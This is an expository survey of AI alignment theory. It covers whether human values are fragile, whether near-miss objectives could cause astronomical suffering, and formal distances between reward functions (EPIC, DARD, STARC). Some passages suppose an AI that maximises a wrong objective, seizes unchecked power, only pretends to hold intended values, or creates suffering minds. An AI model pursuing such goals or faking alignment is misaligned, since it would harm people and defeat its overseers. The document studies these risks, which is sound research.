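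Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that the examples don't support this. Deleting boredom shows that values can't survive having a component set to zero, which is little evidence about smaller errors. Human faces would count as fragile by the same reasoning, because a face without a nose doesn't look human, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and Grace thinks forgetting boredom is a similar mistake, made by somebody trying to write down human values from memory. Writing values down this way may have seemed closer to the plan in 2009, before deep learning became good at learning concepts from examples.

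Grace also asks for a concrete example of a difference that could survive a lot of training and still be disastrous, and whether it would be a slightly different idea of justice or slightly too much weight on satisfaction compared with joy. Whether Grace's intuition is right depends on the shape of the objective. In the budget example, a small error in the weights does almost no damage if each good has diminishing returns, but it can lead the agent to spend all the money on one good if it maximises a plain weighted sum.

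A typical generated face is also a weak test of what a strong optimiser would do. The generator produces images that resemble its training data, whereas an optimiser looks for the image that scores highest. When researchers search for a classifier's highest-scoring image without other constraints, they often get patterns that look like noise to people. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, similarly contrasts recognising cats in new photographs with creating the most cat-like image possible, which probably requires a much more accurate concept of a cat. He adds that it isn't obvious how to run the test. Simply asking an image model for a maximally cat-like picture gives a result that looks quite reasonable.

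Grace expects the gap between learned and human values to shrink with more data, unless training produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values. Some errors don't shrink with more data, such as confusing value with reward in the three-state example.

### How much people already differ

Grace also argues that human values are a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree after thinking things through, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the thinking went. If an AI's values fall within that region, a future it controls should be no worse, on average, than one controlled by some other human. Such a future might still be much worse for you than one shaped by your own values, but so might a future controlled by another person.

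Carlsmith starts from the same observation and finds it less reassuring. The usual theoretical argument for fragility is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. When an agent searches far beyond familiar options, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong objective may be no better than a random outcome when judged by the right one. Carlsmith notes that this argument needs a better account of when and why the two objectives stop agreeing. If the argument does work, it doesn't apply only to AI.

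Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy to repeat the best possible experience forever, or to live in a machine that simulates a good life, which are two of the futures Yudkowsky describes as worthless. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might define the best kind slightly differently, and each would then fill the universe with something the others considered second-rate or worse. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you shouldn't trust anyone else with unlimited power, or even yourself after reading a book that changes your mind a little.

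Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But he points out that people have lived with their differences partly because nobody has had the power to remake everything. Laws and rivals keep each person in check, so we have never seen what anybody would do without those limits. Our history of differing without disaster is therefore evidence about weak optimisers, or strong ones that hold each other back.

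On this view, much of the apparent danger comes from imagining a single agent with total control. Dividing power among many AI systems might not solve the problem, because one might want staples and another drawing pins, and none might want anything people value. A commenter on the essay replies that population growth also adds agents whose values differ from yours, and most people don't consider it a threat. Carlsmith's condition is that whatever is good needs enough power behind it to be protected, which is much less than the power to rule.

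### Goals and limits on action

In the later essay, Carlsmith grants the fragility claim for AI that pursues, as hard as it can, a long-term goal that isn't exactly right. He argues that developers should avoid building such systems and aim instead for AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. The motives of that kind of AI might not have to be exactly right.

His example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two honest people also disagree about unusual cases, and you can still trust both in most situations. A rule against lying works more like a filter than a goal, because an honest person rejects dishonest options and then chooses among the rest for other reasons. A slightly wrong filter lets through some options it should have blocked, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to look for the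 most extreme option.

If an AI with a filter also has an ambitious goal, it will search for the best plan that gets past the filter, and a strong search may find precisely the plans that the filter wrongly allows. Carlsmith considers this one of the biggest problems for the approach. Another problem is how much weight to give the filter, since the goal will override a weak one and an absolute one may make the AI too cautious to be useful. He also acknowledges that unfamiliar motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, but he claims that nobody has yet given a good argument that small errors in such filters usually lead to catastrophe.

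### What the theorems contribute

The formal results support part of Yudkowsky's position. The existence theorems of Cross and colleagues show that a low error rate is not sufficient by itself, but they don't show that a typical mutation of a specification is harmful. "Falls off rapidly" is a claim about typical mutations, or about those that training produces, and it remains unproved. The information bound comes closest to a general result, but it depends heavily on the assumption that people's approval of one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones, and Grace denies something close to this.

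The theorems also assume a powerful maximiser. They describe what it would do with a faulty objective, but not whether developers will build one, whether it will face rivals, or whether people could correct it before outcomes start to worsen. Carlsmith's disagreement with Yudkowsky is mostly about these questions, so a proof about objectives alone couldn't settle it.

Yudkowsky now puts less weight on small errors. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't rely heavily on the fragility thesis, because current methods are too crude to get an objective almost right. He expects training to get some parts of an objective roughly right on familiar cases, but he expects the outcomes that maximise those parts to be very different from what the developers hoped for.

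## Whether a near miss can be worse than a complete miss

If human values are as fragile as Yudkowsky believes, an AI that almost shares them might create a future no better than one full of paperclips. Some people who worry mainly about suffering think that future could be much worse. In their view, outcomes needn't improve steadily as an objective approaches the true one, and an AI with 90% of human values could be more dangerous than an AI with none.

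Regret measures only how far a result falls short of the best possible one, so it is little help here. A future can fall far short of the best and still be better than the present. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds two reference points to the usual best and worst cases to separate disappointments from catastrophes.

### A scale for outcomes

The full scale has four points:

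- Best-case value is what an agent would achieve if it knew exactly how the world works and what people want, and tried to provide it.
- Baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent.
- Orthogonal value is the value of a world whose history has nothing to do with what people want.
- Worst-case value is what a fully informed agent would achieve by making things as bad as possible for people.

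Marklund and colleagues treat the drop from baseline to orthogonal value as a full catastrophe, and measure lesser ones as a share of it. For any η between 0 and 1, a result V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ V∅ − η(V∅ − V⊥),

where V∅ is baseline value and V⊥ is orthogonal value. (Cross and colleagues use the same term differently, for a true value of at most η.) A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people below baseline, but only by a tiny share of the drop.

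Their mathematical example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares that wraps round at the edges. The state of the world is a position on the grid. One randomly chosen square is the best for people, with a reward of about 1, and another is the worst, with a reward of about −1. Both rewards fade almost to zero within 12 squares. By the time people consider deploying an agent, their past efforts have brought the world fairly close to the best square. Without the agent, they bring it one step closer four times out of five. Each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.9, so the total always lies between −10 and 10.

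Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 is what people would get if the world stayed where it is and 3.7 comes from improvements they would make. Orthogonal value is 0, because a path chosen without regard to the two special squares is as likely to pass near one as the other. An agent that reduced the total to 3.9 would therefore be 0.5-catastrophic. These values are averages over everything the designers don't know, so a result of 0 could mean a world that is reliably neutral for people or an equal chance of a good world and a bad one.

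A second example, based on the computer game Minecraft, shows why losing the whole difference is rightly called a catastrophe. A designer has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each able to hold any of 440 kinds of block. The designer is terrified of spiders, so the worst possible city is one where every building looks like a giant spider.

To define orthogonal value here, Marklund and colleagues use a random history that is independent of what the designer wants. Of all such histories, they choose the one whose probabilities take the shortest computer program to describe. One very short program makes every arrangement of blocks equally likely and another fills the world with air, but neither produces a city. They argue informally that no program this short could favour worlds with beautiful parks, because it would have to describe a park. It couldn't favour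 spider buildings for the same reason. If a structure requires 100 particular blocks, the chance that it appears anywhere in a random world is about 1 in 10²⁵⁵, whether it is a fountain or a spider.

Orthogonal value is therefore terrible for the designer but far better than the worst case. Marklund and colleagues think most of the worry about AI concerns outcomes between baseline and orthogonal value. People who clear a rainforest do great harm to the animals in it, but less than if they had set out to torture them. Similarly, researchers mostly fear an AI that ruins things while pursuing another goal, which should be less bad than an equally capable AI whose goal is to make people suffer.

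That reasoning is convincing for goals unrelated to human values, but a near miss is related to them. A copy of the designer's objective with a few mistakes already describes the parks, and perhaps the spiders too, so the argument about short programs doesn't apply. The scale also stops at orthogonal value, so an empty world and a world full of spider buildings are both 1-catastrophic, even though the dispute about near misses is largely about the difference between them.

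### Minds that come out slightly wrong

An AI that maximises paperclips has little reason to create anything that can feel, except to help make paperclips. But an AI that aims to create happy lives will make a great many minds, and if its concept of happiness is wrong, it may repeat the mistake in all of them.

In a scenario that Tomasik's essay on the Reducing Suffering website calls MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik suggests how this might happen. An AI that has to simulate human lives might leave out some detail to save computing power, and the imperfect copies might develop mental disorders or go mad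 in surroundings that don't suit them.

Tomasik expects each mind to suffer far less than in SignFlip, where the AI tries to make things as bad as possible, but there could be enormous numbers of minds. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that a single star might support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those suffered terribly, that would be 10¹⁶ minds, roughly 100,000 times the number of people who have ever lived.

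Sotala and Gloor use the term "flawed realization" for an AI that gets human values mostly right but has a flaw that drastically changes the result. The flaw could come from learning values from history, rather than from a mistake about how minds work. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they considered the improper dreams it might cause worse than the pain. An AI might give too much weight to ideas like this, or to the human habit of celebrating cruelty. Sotala and Gloor conclude that small changes to a recipe for utopia may lead to much more suffering than goals completely different from ours.

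The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (s-risks are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale) argues that most failures wouldn't produce an AI that tries to increase suffering, because most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. But if training almost succeeds, suffering becomes an important factor in the AI's decisions, and an error could make the AI seek it instead of avoiding it. The guide's example is the GPT-2 bug.

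None of these texts estimates the probability of a near miss. Sotala and Gloor argue that risks of astronomical suffering, from all causes together, are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. According to the later guide, the worst of these risks are much less likely than extinction.

Tomasik points out that people sometimes do harm in this way without any AI. Some Buddhist groups buy captive birds to set them free, and hunters wait nearby to catch the birds and start the cycle again. Hunters would not catch birds for this purpose if nobody cared about them. He accepts that concern for animals presumably does more good than harm today, but doubts that the same must hold for a powerful AI that almost shares that concern.

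Extending that concern could even make MisconfiguredMinds worse. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and a cow's has about 3 billion, so by a crude calculation an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Many animal advocates think a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a person. By their standards, a universe of miserable cows would contain more suffering than a universe of miserable people.

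Tomasik considers a theory that counts only happiness safest against a sign flip, but it would not protect against an AI that builds minds badly. If the AI might do that, he prefers negative utilitarianism, because an AI that followed it wouldn't fill the universe with minds.

### A risk that rises before it falls

Tomasik plots the risk of a near miss against the amount of alignment research, the work of making AI pursue what people want. The curve has the same shape as the Laffer curve in economics, in which a government raises no revenue at a tax rate of 0% or 100% but some in between. With no alignment research, AI isn't aimed at human values and so can't narrowly miss them, while perfect research would avoid a miss altogether. The risk is highest somewhere in between, so more research increases or reduces it depending on which side of the peak we are on.

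His curve has no numbers, but a simple invented model shows what it implies. Suppose an AI's builders must first aim it at human values and then get the details right, and research gives them the same chance x of succeeding at each step. The AI is then indifferent to people with probability 1 − x, a near miss with probability x(1 − x), and a success with probability x². Success counts as 1 and indifference as 0. The last three columns show the average result under three views of how good or bad a near miss is.

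| x | Indifferent | Near miss | Success | Average if a near miss is worth 0.5 | Average if worth −1 | Average if worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 19% | 6% | 0.16 | −0.13 | −1.81 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.38 | 0 | −2.25 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 19% | 56% | 0.66 | 0.38 | −1.31 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 81% | 0.86 | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

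The chance of a near miss is always highest at x = 0.5, but whether research does harm before x reaches that point depends on how good or bad a near miss is. If a near miss is half as good as success, all research helps. If it is as bad as success is good, research makes things worse until x reaches 0.25 and improves them after that. If it is ten times as bad as that, things get worse until x is about 0.45, and people would be better off with no research unless they could push x above 0.91.

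The guide from the Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that alignment research is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks, partly because slightly better alignment could make near misses more likely. It also notes that alignment might help malevolent people control a powerful AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses a similar dilemma that doesn't depend on near misses. An AI that does what its users want may help them cause a catastrophe, while an AI that doesn't may cause one by itself. Tomasik's curve counts only near misses, so it falls to zero at perfect alignment, but the total risk might not fall to zero.

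Tomasik thinks people worried about near misses can probably achieve more by studying how to avoid them than by trying to speed up or slow down alignment research in general. One approach, proposed by Yudkowsky, is to keep AI designs far from the dangerous ones. Sotala and Gloor also suggest fallback goals, simpler aims that take over if the main objective fails certain safety checks. These need to be chosen carefully. If the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, for instance, rival AIs could try to make the AI do what they wanted by creating suffering or threatening to.

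### What an indifferent AI might do

The argument so far assumes that an indifferent AI would leave the universe almost free of suffering. Tomasik doubts this, because such an AI might run detailed simulations of brains, ecosystems or other civilisations to learn about them. The simulated creatures might suffer, and the AI would have no reason to prevent it.

An AI might also build large numbers of simpler minds to work for it. Sotala and Gloor note that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour well, so an AI might use something like pain to control its robots. It might have less use for happiness. According to one psychological theory, positive emotions encourage people to play and to build skills and friendships, which an AI might not want its workers to do. The workers could then feel fear and distress but almost no joy. This depends on whether digital minds can suffer and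 how complicated they have to be to suffer, and philosophers disagree about both.

In the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik uses figures he calls made-up to compare a future under an AI with goals unrelated to ours with one under an AI with human-inspired values. The units are arbitrary, and negative numbers stand for suffering.

| Source | Unrelated goals | Human-inspired values |
|---|---|---|
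| Minds inside its robots and programs | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | not listed |
| Simulations that people value for themselves, such as violent games | not listed | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | not listed | −15 |
| Preserved or simulated wild nature | not listed | −3.2 |
| Unexpected ways to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
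| Unexpected ways to reduce suffering | not listed | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The totals differ by less than 10%, and a modest change to any of the larger guesses would reverse their order. The table leaves out near misses and happiness. It mainly shows that an indifferent AI isn't obviously the safe option, even for somebody who cares only about suffering. Tomasik also gives a reason to expect less suffering from an indifferent AI. Once it has built its paperclip factories, it may need few intelligent minds to run them, and unlike human values, finished paperclips don't require constant activity.

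An indifferent AI may therefore produce a future worse than orthogonal value, which describes a world that ignores people but isn't full of suffering workers. Marklund and colleagues originally defined their lower reference point as the result of a very capable agent pursuing an unrelated goal. They dropped that definition because it depends on what such an agent would do in a particular environment. Tomasik and his readers can't be sure what that would be.

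### How much the worst cases count

Tomasik gives two other replies to his own argument. First, an AI that gets happiness slightly wrong might still share the human horror of the worst agonies, such as being tortured or eaten alive, and avoid creating minds that endure them, whereas an AI with no such values might simulate these agonies whenever it was useful. Second, a near-miss AI might misunderstand what sentience is and so create fewer feeling minds than a fully aligned one would.

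The Minecraft example supports a third reply, that the very worst outcomes are narrow targets. Random damage to a description of a park is unlikely to turn it into a description of a spider. But a sign flip isn't random damage, and it can reach the worst outcome without a new description. The reply is therefore a strong answer to the worry that MisconfiguredMinds could become as bad as possible by accident, but a much weaker answer to SignFlip.

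Near misses could be worse than complete misses on average even if very few of them are worse. Suppose a typical near miss contains half as much suffering as an indifferent AI's future, and a sign flip contains a million times as much as that future. Near misses are then worse on average if more than one in two million of them is a sign flip. For this reason, Tomasik thinks SignFlip and more realistic errors like it might make near misses the greater danger, but he has no firm opinion.

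### Suffering against lost happiness

People who agreed about what each AI would do might still disagree about which future was worse. Suppose four possible futures have the numbers of happy and miserable lives below, and a miserable life is w times as bad as a happy life is good. The value of a future is then the number of happy lives minus w times the number of miserable ones.

| Future | Happy lives | Miserable lives | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 1,000 |
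|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1,000 | 60 | 994 | 940 | 400 | −59,000 |
| Mild near miss | 700 | 300 | 670 | 400 | −2,300 | −299,300 |
| Severe near miss | 300 | 700 | 230 | −400 | −6,700 | −699,700 |
| Indifferent AI | 0 | 50 | −5 | −50 | −500 | −50,000 |

Each row is better than the one below it only if w is below about 0.46. For a classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and misery equally, the severe near miss is worse than the indifferent AI, but the mild one is much better. If w is above 2.8, both near misses are worse than the indifferent AI. If w is above 100, so is success, because it has slightly more misery in these invented numbers, as it does in Tomasik's estimates.

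Some moral views don't fit into the table. Sotala and Gloor describe the intuition that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. On that view, if any of the miserable lives were as bad as torture, only the number of those lives would matter. Another common intuition is that making people happy is important but creating more happy people is not. The empty part of an indifferent AI's universe would then be no loss, which again favours it over a near miss. But people alive now would still lose a great deal if the indifferent AI killed them, and a near-miss AI might keep them alive.

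The weight on suffering, w, also affects the scale that Marklund and colleagues propose. Their definition requires baseline value to be higher than orthogonal value, and they expect exceptions only in contrived cases. Suppose that the baseline, a world without AI, would contain 100 happy lives and 10 miserable ones, and that the orthogonal world, one unrelated to human preferences, would contain no lives. The baseline is worth 90 if w is 1 but −9,900 if w is 1,000, while the empty world is worth 0 in both cases. Somebody who gives suffering the higher weight would therefore consider the change from baseline to orthogonal value an improvement, although the definition treats it as a catastrophe.

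## Formal distances between reward functions

Calling a proxy a near miss implies that we can tell how near it is to the true objective. Counting changed characters, comparing numerical weights and counting wrong scores all gave misleading results in the budget and railway examples. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several distances designed for reward functions. These distances compare how two functions rank policies.

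A useful distance should be zero whenever two reward functions rank all policies the same way, no matter how much their values differ. A small distance should also guarantee a small regret.

Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, doesn't measure how differently two reward functions rank policies. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant can move it far from the original without changing any choice, and a reward function with tiny values is close to its negative even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

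A pseudometric is a distance that can be zero between two different objects. It must still be the same in both directions, and going through a third object must never be shorter than going directly.

### Rewards that change nothing

Engineers often add small rewards for progress, because an agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal learns slowly. This is called reward shaping. One kind, potential-based shaping, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, as rescaling and constant shifts do. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor for each step of delay.

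Suppose a game rewards only reaching a key, and an engineer assigns a potential of 10 to the top of a ladder on the way there and 0 to every other place. With γ at 0.99, stepping onto the top rung gives a reward of 9.9, each further step spent there gives −0.1, and leaving gives −10. Whether the agent stays forever or leaves at once, the discounted penalties total exactly 9.9 and cancel the initial reward. The agent therefore has no reason to stay, unlike the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* that a learned reward kept standing on the ladder.

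The same cancelling happens in general. Over a whole history, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. No policy can change the starting state, so the extra rewards don't affect which policies are best. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any other kind of added reward does change which policies are best for some environment and original reward function.

### EPIC

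*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first distance that ignores all these changes, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Until then, researchers usually tested a learned reward function by training an agent on it and measuring how much true reward the agent earned. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward function. A good result can also mislead. Suppose people prefer destination A to B and B to C, but the learned function ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the destination people like least.

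EPIC compares the reward functions directly, in three steps. The first puts each function into a standard, or canonical, form that removes shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. A high potential at the destination raises the reward for arriving there but lowers the reward for every step that starts there, so adding γ times the average reward for those later steps cancels the increase. The second average cancels the effect of the starting state's potential, and the third removes constant shifts.

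A world with two rooms, X and Y, is a numerical example of the cancelling. The true reward is zero everywhere, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and shaping gives X a potential of 0 and Y a potential of 10.

| Step | Shaped reward | Correction for destination | Correction for start | Correction for overall average | Canonical reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | +4.05 | −4.5 | +0.45 | 0 |
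| X to Y | 9 | −4.95 | −4.5 | +0.45 | 0 |
| Y to X | −10 | +4.05 | +5.5 | +0.45 | 0 |
| Y to Y | −1 | −4.95 | +5.5 | +0.45 | 0 |

The second step divides each canonical reward function by its size, which removes differences of scale. The third takes half the Euclidean distance between the results, weighting each kind of transition by how often it occurs in a sample. The result equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two canonical reward functions. The distance is 0 for equivalent functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and at its maximum of 1 for exact opposites such as V and −V.

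Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly on the wrong reward function has a regret of at most

16 × K × ‖R‖₂ × D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward function. K measures how badly the sample underrepresents what the agents will do. Suppose a certain step makes up a millionth of the sample, but at some moment the trained agent has a 1% chance of taking it. K must then be at least 10,000. If the sample covers all steps equally, K is at most the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 100 states, four actions and γ at 0.99, that limit is 40,000, and the multiplier 16K/(1 − γ) reaches 64 million. The regret does vanish as the distance approaches zero, but with multipliers like this the bound guarantees almost nothing at a distance of 0.01.

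In experiments, EPIC did better than its bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues used a simulated maze in which an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions by several methods, measured their distances from the true one, and trained agents on them. The table gives distances for samples collected by an agent acting at random, by an expert, and by a mixture of the two. Returns closer to zero are better, and an agent trained on the true reward had a return of −5.19.

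| Reward function | Distance, random sample | Distance, expert sample | Distance, mixed sample | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Fitted to preferences between clips | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Inferred from behaviour, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Inferred from behaviour, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
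| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned functions, a low distance went with a good return, even in a second maze with the wall in a different place. The researchers designed the last function, Mirage, to fool the measurement. It is correct everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The expert never goes near that spot, so Mirage looks identical to the true reward on the expert's sample. Yet an agent trained on Mirage does about as badly as the worst of the others. Mirage resembles the thin spikes that Cross and colleagues used in their proof, but it occurs in an ordinary simulated maze. The mixed sample exposed it because its paths got past the wall and also wandered. Gleave and colleagues accept that no test that treats a reward function as a black box can predict anything about steps the test doesn't cover.

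### Steps that cannot happen

To compute the canonical form, EPIC needs rewards for steps between every pair of states, including impossible steps. A hand-written formula can supply rewards for the impossible steps, but a learned reward network has not been trained on them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, for which the network will output a meaningless number.

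Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose the steps:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. A step from S′ to S″ may still be impossible, but it is usually much closer to a real step than teleporting is. The final comparison still uses correlation.

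Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on a simulated robot arm. An agent trained on a reward function fitted to labels scored 82.3, about the same as one trained on the true reward, while an agent trained on a function fitted to preferences scored only 32.8. On a sample of random behaviour, the preference-fitted function was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC (0.165, against 0.182 for the label-fitted one), but the label-fitted function was closer under DARD (0.050 against 0.064). In a second task, steering past bouncing balls, a well-fitted reward function had an EPIC distance of 0.69, about what an unrelated function would have, and a DARD distance of 0.03.

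DARD gives up some generality for this accuracy. EPIC makes no assumption about how the environment works, so the distances it gives can still hold if the environment changes, whereas DARD assumes that the environment will stay much the same. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all nearby steps have almost the same reward, as when a robot moves a millimetre at a time towards a target. The differences it compares are then much smaller than the noise in the learned reward function.

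### STARC: sound and complete

EPIC and DARD both fail to account for another harmless change. Suppose pressing a button takes the agent to room A or room B with equal probability. A reward of 2 for arriving in A and 0 for arriving in B has the same average as a reward of 1 for arriving in either, so switching between them changes no policy's value. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds on an earlier theorem by Skalse and Abate that completes the list of harmless changes. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of shaping, positive rescaling and this kind of redistribution turns one into the other.

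Leaving out redistribution can hide a complete reversal. In an invented example, an agent has two buttons, and pressing either one takes it to A or B with equal probability, wherever it starts.

| | Reward on reaching A | Reward on reaching B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, button 1 | 1,001 | −999 | 1 |
| True reward, button 2 | 999 | −1,001 | −1 |
| Proxy, button 1 | 999 | −1,001 | −1 |
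| Proxy, button 2 | 1,001 | −999 | 1 |

The large numbers dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is only 0.001. But the agent can choose only the button, not which room it reaches, and under the proxy it chooses the wrong button every time. Making the large numbers even larger would bring the distance as close to zero as we like without changing the agent's choice. The EPIC bound still holds because it grows with the size of the rewards, but a bound in the thousands is no use when the agent can gain or lose at most 2 per step.

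STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances, all built in the same three steps. First, a canonical form removes both shaping and redistribution. Then the result is divided by its size, and finally some standard distance compares the two. Gleave is a co-author, and the main difference from EPIC is in the first step. One suitable canonical form starts from any fixed policy, such as acting at random. If V^π(s) is the value of following that policy from state s, then

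c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)],

where the average is over the states S′ to which the action might lead. What remains is how much better or worse the action is than what the fixed policy would normally get from s. In the example with two buttons, the true reward leaves 1 and −1 and the proxy leaves −1 and 1, so with the usual scaling the distance is 1, the maximum.

Skalse and colleagues define two properties that a distance d should have. J₁(π) is the value of policy π under the true reward R₁, and the range of J₁ is the gap between its best and worst values.

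- A distance is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever the proxy R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, the true loss J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) is at most U × range × d(R₁, R₂).
- A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any R₁ and R₂, some such pair of policies has a true loss of at least L × range × d(R₁, R₂). It must also be zero between two functions that each score all policies alike.

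Soundness means that a small distance limits the damage, which rules out false reassurance. Completeness rules out false alarms by ensuring that a serious loss is possible whenever the distance is large. The constants must work for every pair of reward functions, but they may differ between environments.

All STARC distances have both properties. EPIC has neither, and DARD is not always complete. In one counterexample, the agent moves around a loop of three states whatever it does, so every policy has the same value. DARD still gives a positive distance between the two reward functions because they differ on steps that can never happen.

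Any other sound and complete distance must match STARC up to constant factors. Let W be the largest relative loss between any two policies that the proxy ranks the wrong way. If d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete, then for some positive constants, W lies between L₁d₁ and U₁d₁, and also between L₂d₂ and U₂d₂, so d₂ lies between (L₁/U₂)d₁ and (U₁/L₂)d₁. In this sense, Skalse and colleagues call their work essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between reward functions. But the factors can be large, and two STARC distances may differ on which of two proxies is closer to the true reward.

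They found differences of this kind in experiments on small, randomly generated worlds with 32 states and four actions. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions and checked how well 223 distances tracked the regret of maximising the wrong one. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for a STARC distance using the canonical form above. Measuring size and distance by absolute rather than squared differences raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. With EPIC's canonical form, using the largest single difference instead lowered the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052.

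In a larger environment, a simulated robot arm, the distance had to be estimated from samples. On a scale with a maximum of 2, the estimates were 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward, 1.38 for a random reward function, and 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is zero. The order was right, but the estimates were too inaccurate to use in a regret bound.

### When a small distance allows the worst outcome

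In a single choice with no later steps, the canonical form only has to remove constant shifts. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two reward functions' scores, with every outcome weighted equally.

At the railway junction with four settings, the agent's scores match people's except that it scores the crash 1 instead of 0. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.13, so the distance is √(1.13/2), or about 0.75. That is slightly further than an unrelated objective would be, which seems right for a proxy that makes the agent crash the trains.

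Suppose there are 1,000 states with true scores of 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999. The proxy matches these scores except that it gives the worst state a score of 1. The correlation is 0.994 and the distance is 0.055, yet the agent picks the worst state. For N states scored this way, the distance is √(3/(N + 1)), so with a million states it falls to 0.0017, and the agent still picks the worst one.

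A proxy can also be far from the true reward without causing any loss. If it gives the best of the 1,000 states its correct score but puts the other 999 in reverse order, the distance is 0.9985, but the agent loses nothing.

| Agent's scores | Correlation ρ | Distance | Loss from maximising them, share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's scores, doubled and raised by three | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 states, worst raised to the top | 0.994 | 0.055 | 100% |
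| 1,000 states, unrelated scores | 0 | 0.71 | 50% on average |
| Four railway settings, crash raised to the top | −0.13 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 1,000 states, best correct and the rest reversed | −0.994 | 0.9985 | 0% |
| The exact negative, −V | −1 | 1 | 100% |

Neither extreme contradicts the theorems. Soundness means only that the loss, as a share of the range, is at most U times the distance, and U can grow with the size of the world. With 1,000 states, U has to be at least 1/0.055, or about 18, to cover the proxy that picks the worst state. With a million states, it has to be at least 577. U = √(2N) is always enough in a choice among N outcomes. To guarantee a loss below 10% with that value, the distance has to be under 0.0022 for 1,000 states and under 0.00007 for a million.

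Completeness concerns the worst pair of policies, which need not include the agent's final choice. The proxy that reverses 999 states ranks the worst state above the second best. An agent that maximises this proxy will still choose the best state whenever it is available. If the best state becomes unavailable, the agent will choose the worst one, as in the example with A, B and C.

The constant U depends on the shape of the world as well as its size. Each reward function is an arrow, and if the angle between two of them is θ, then ρ is cos θ and the distance is sin(θ/2). In the disc from the earlier geometric examples, a constant of 2 is enough. In the triangle 10 wide and 1 high, turning the arrow by just over 5.7 degrees sends the agent from the highest point to the lowest. The distance between the two reward functions is then 0.05, so U must be at least 20.

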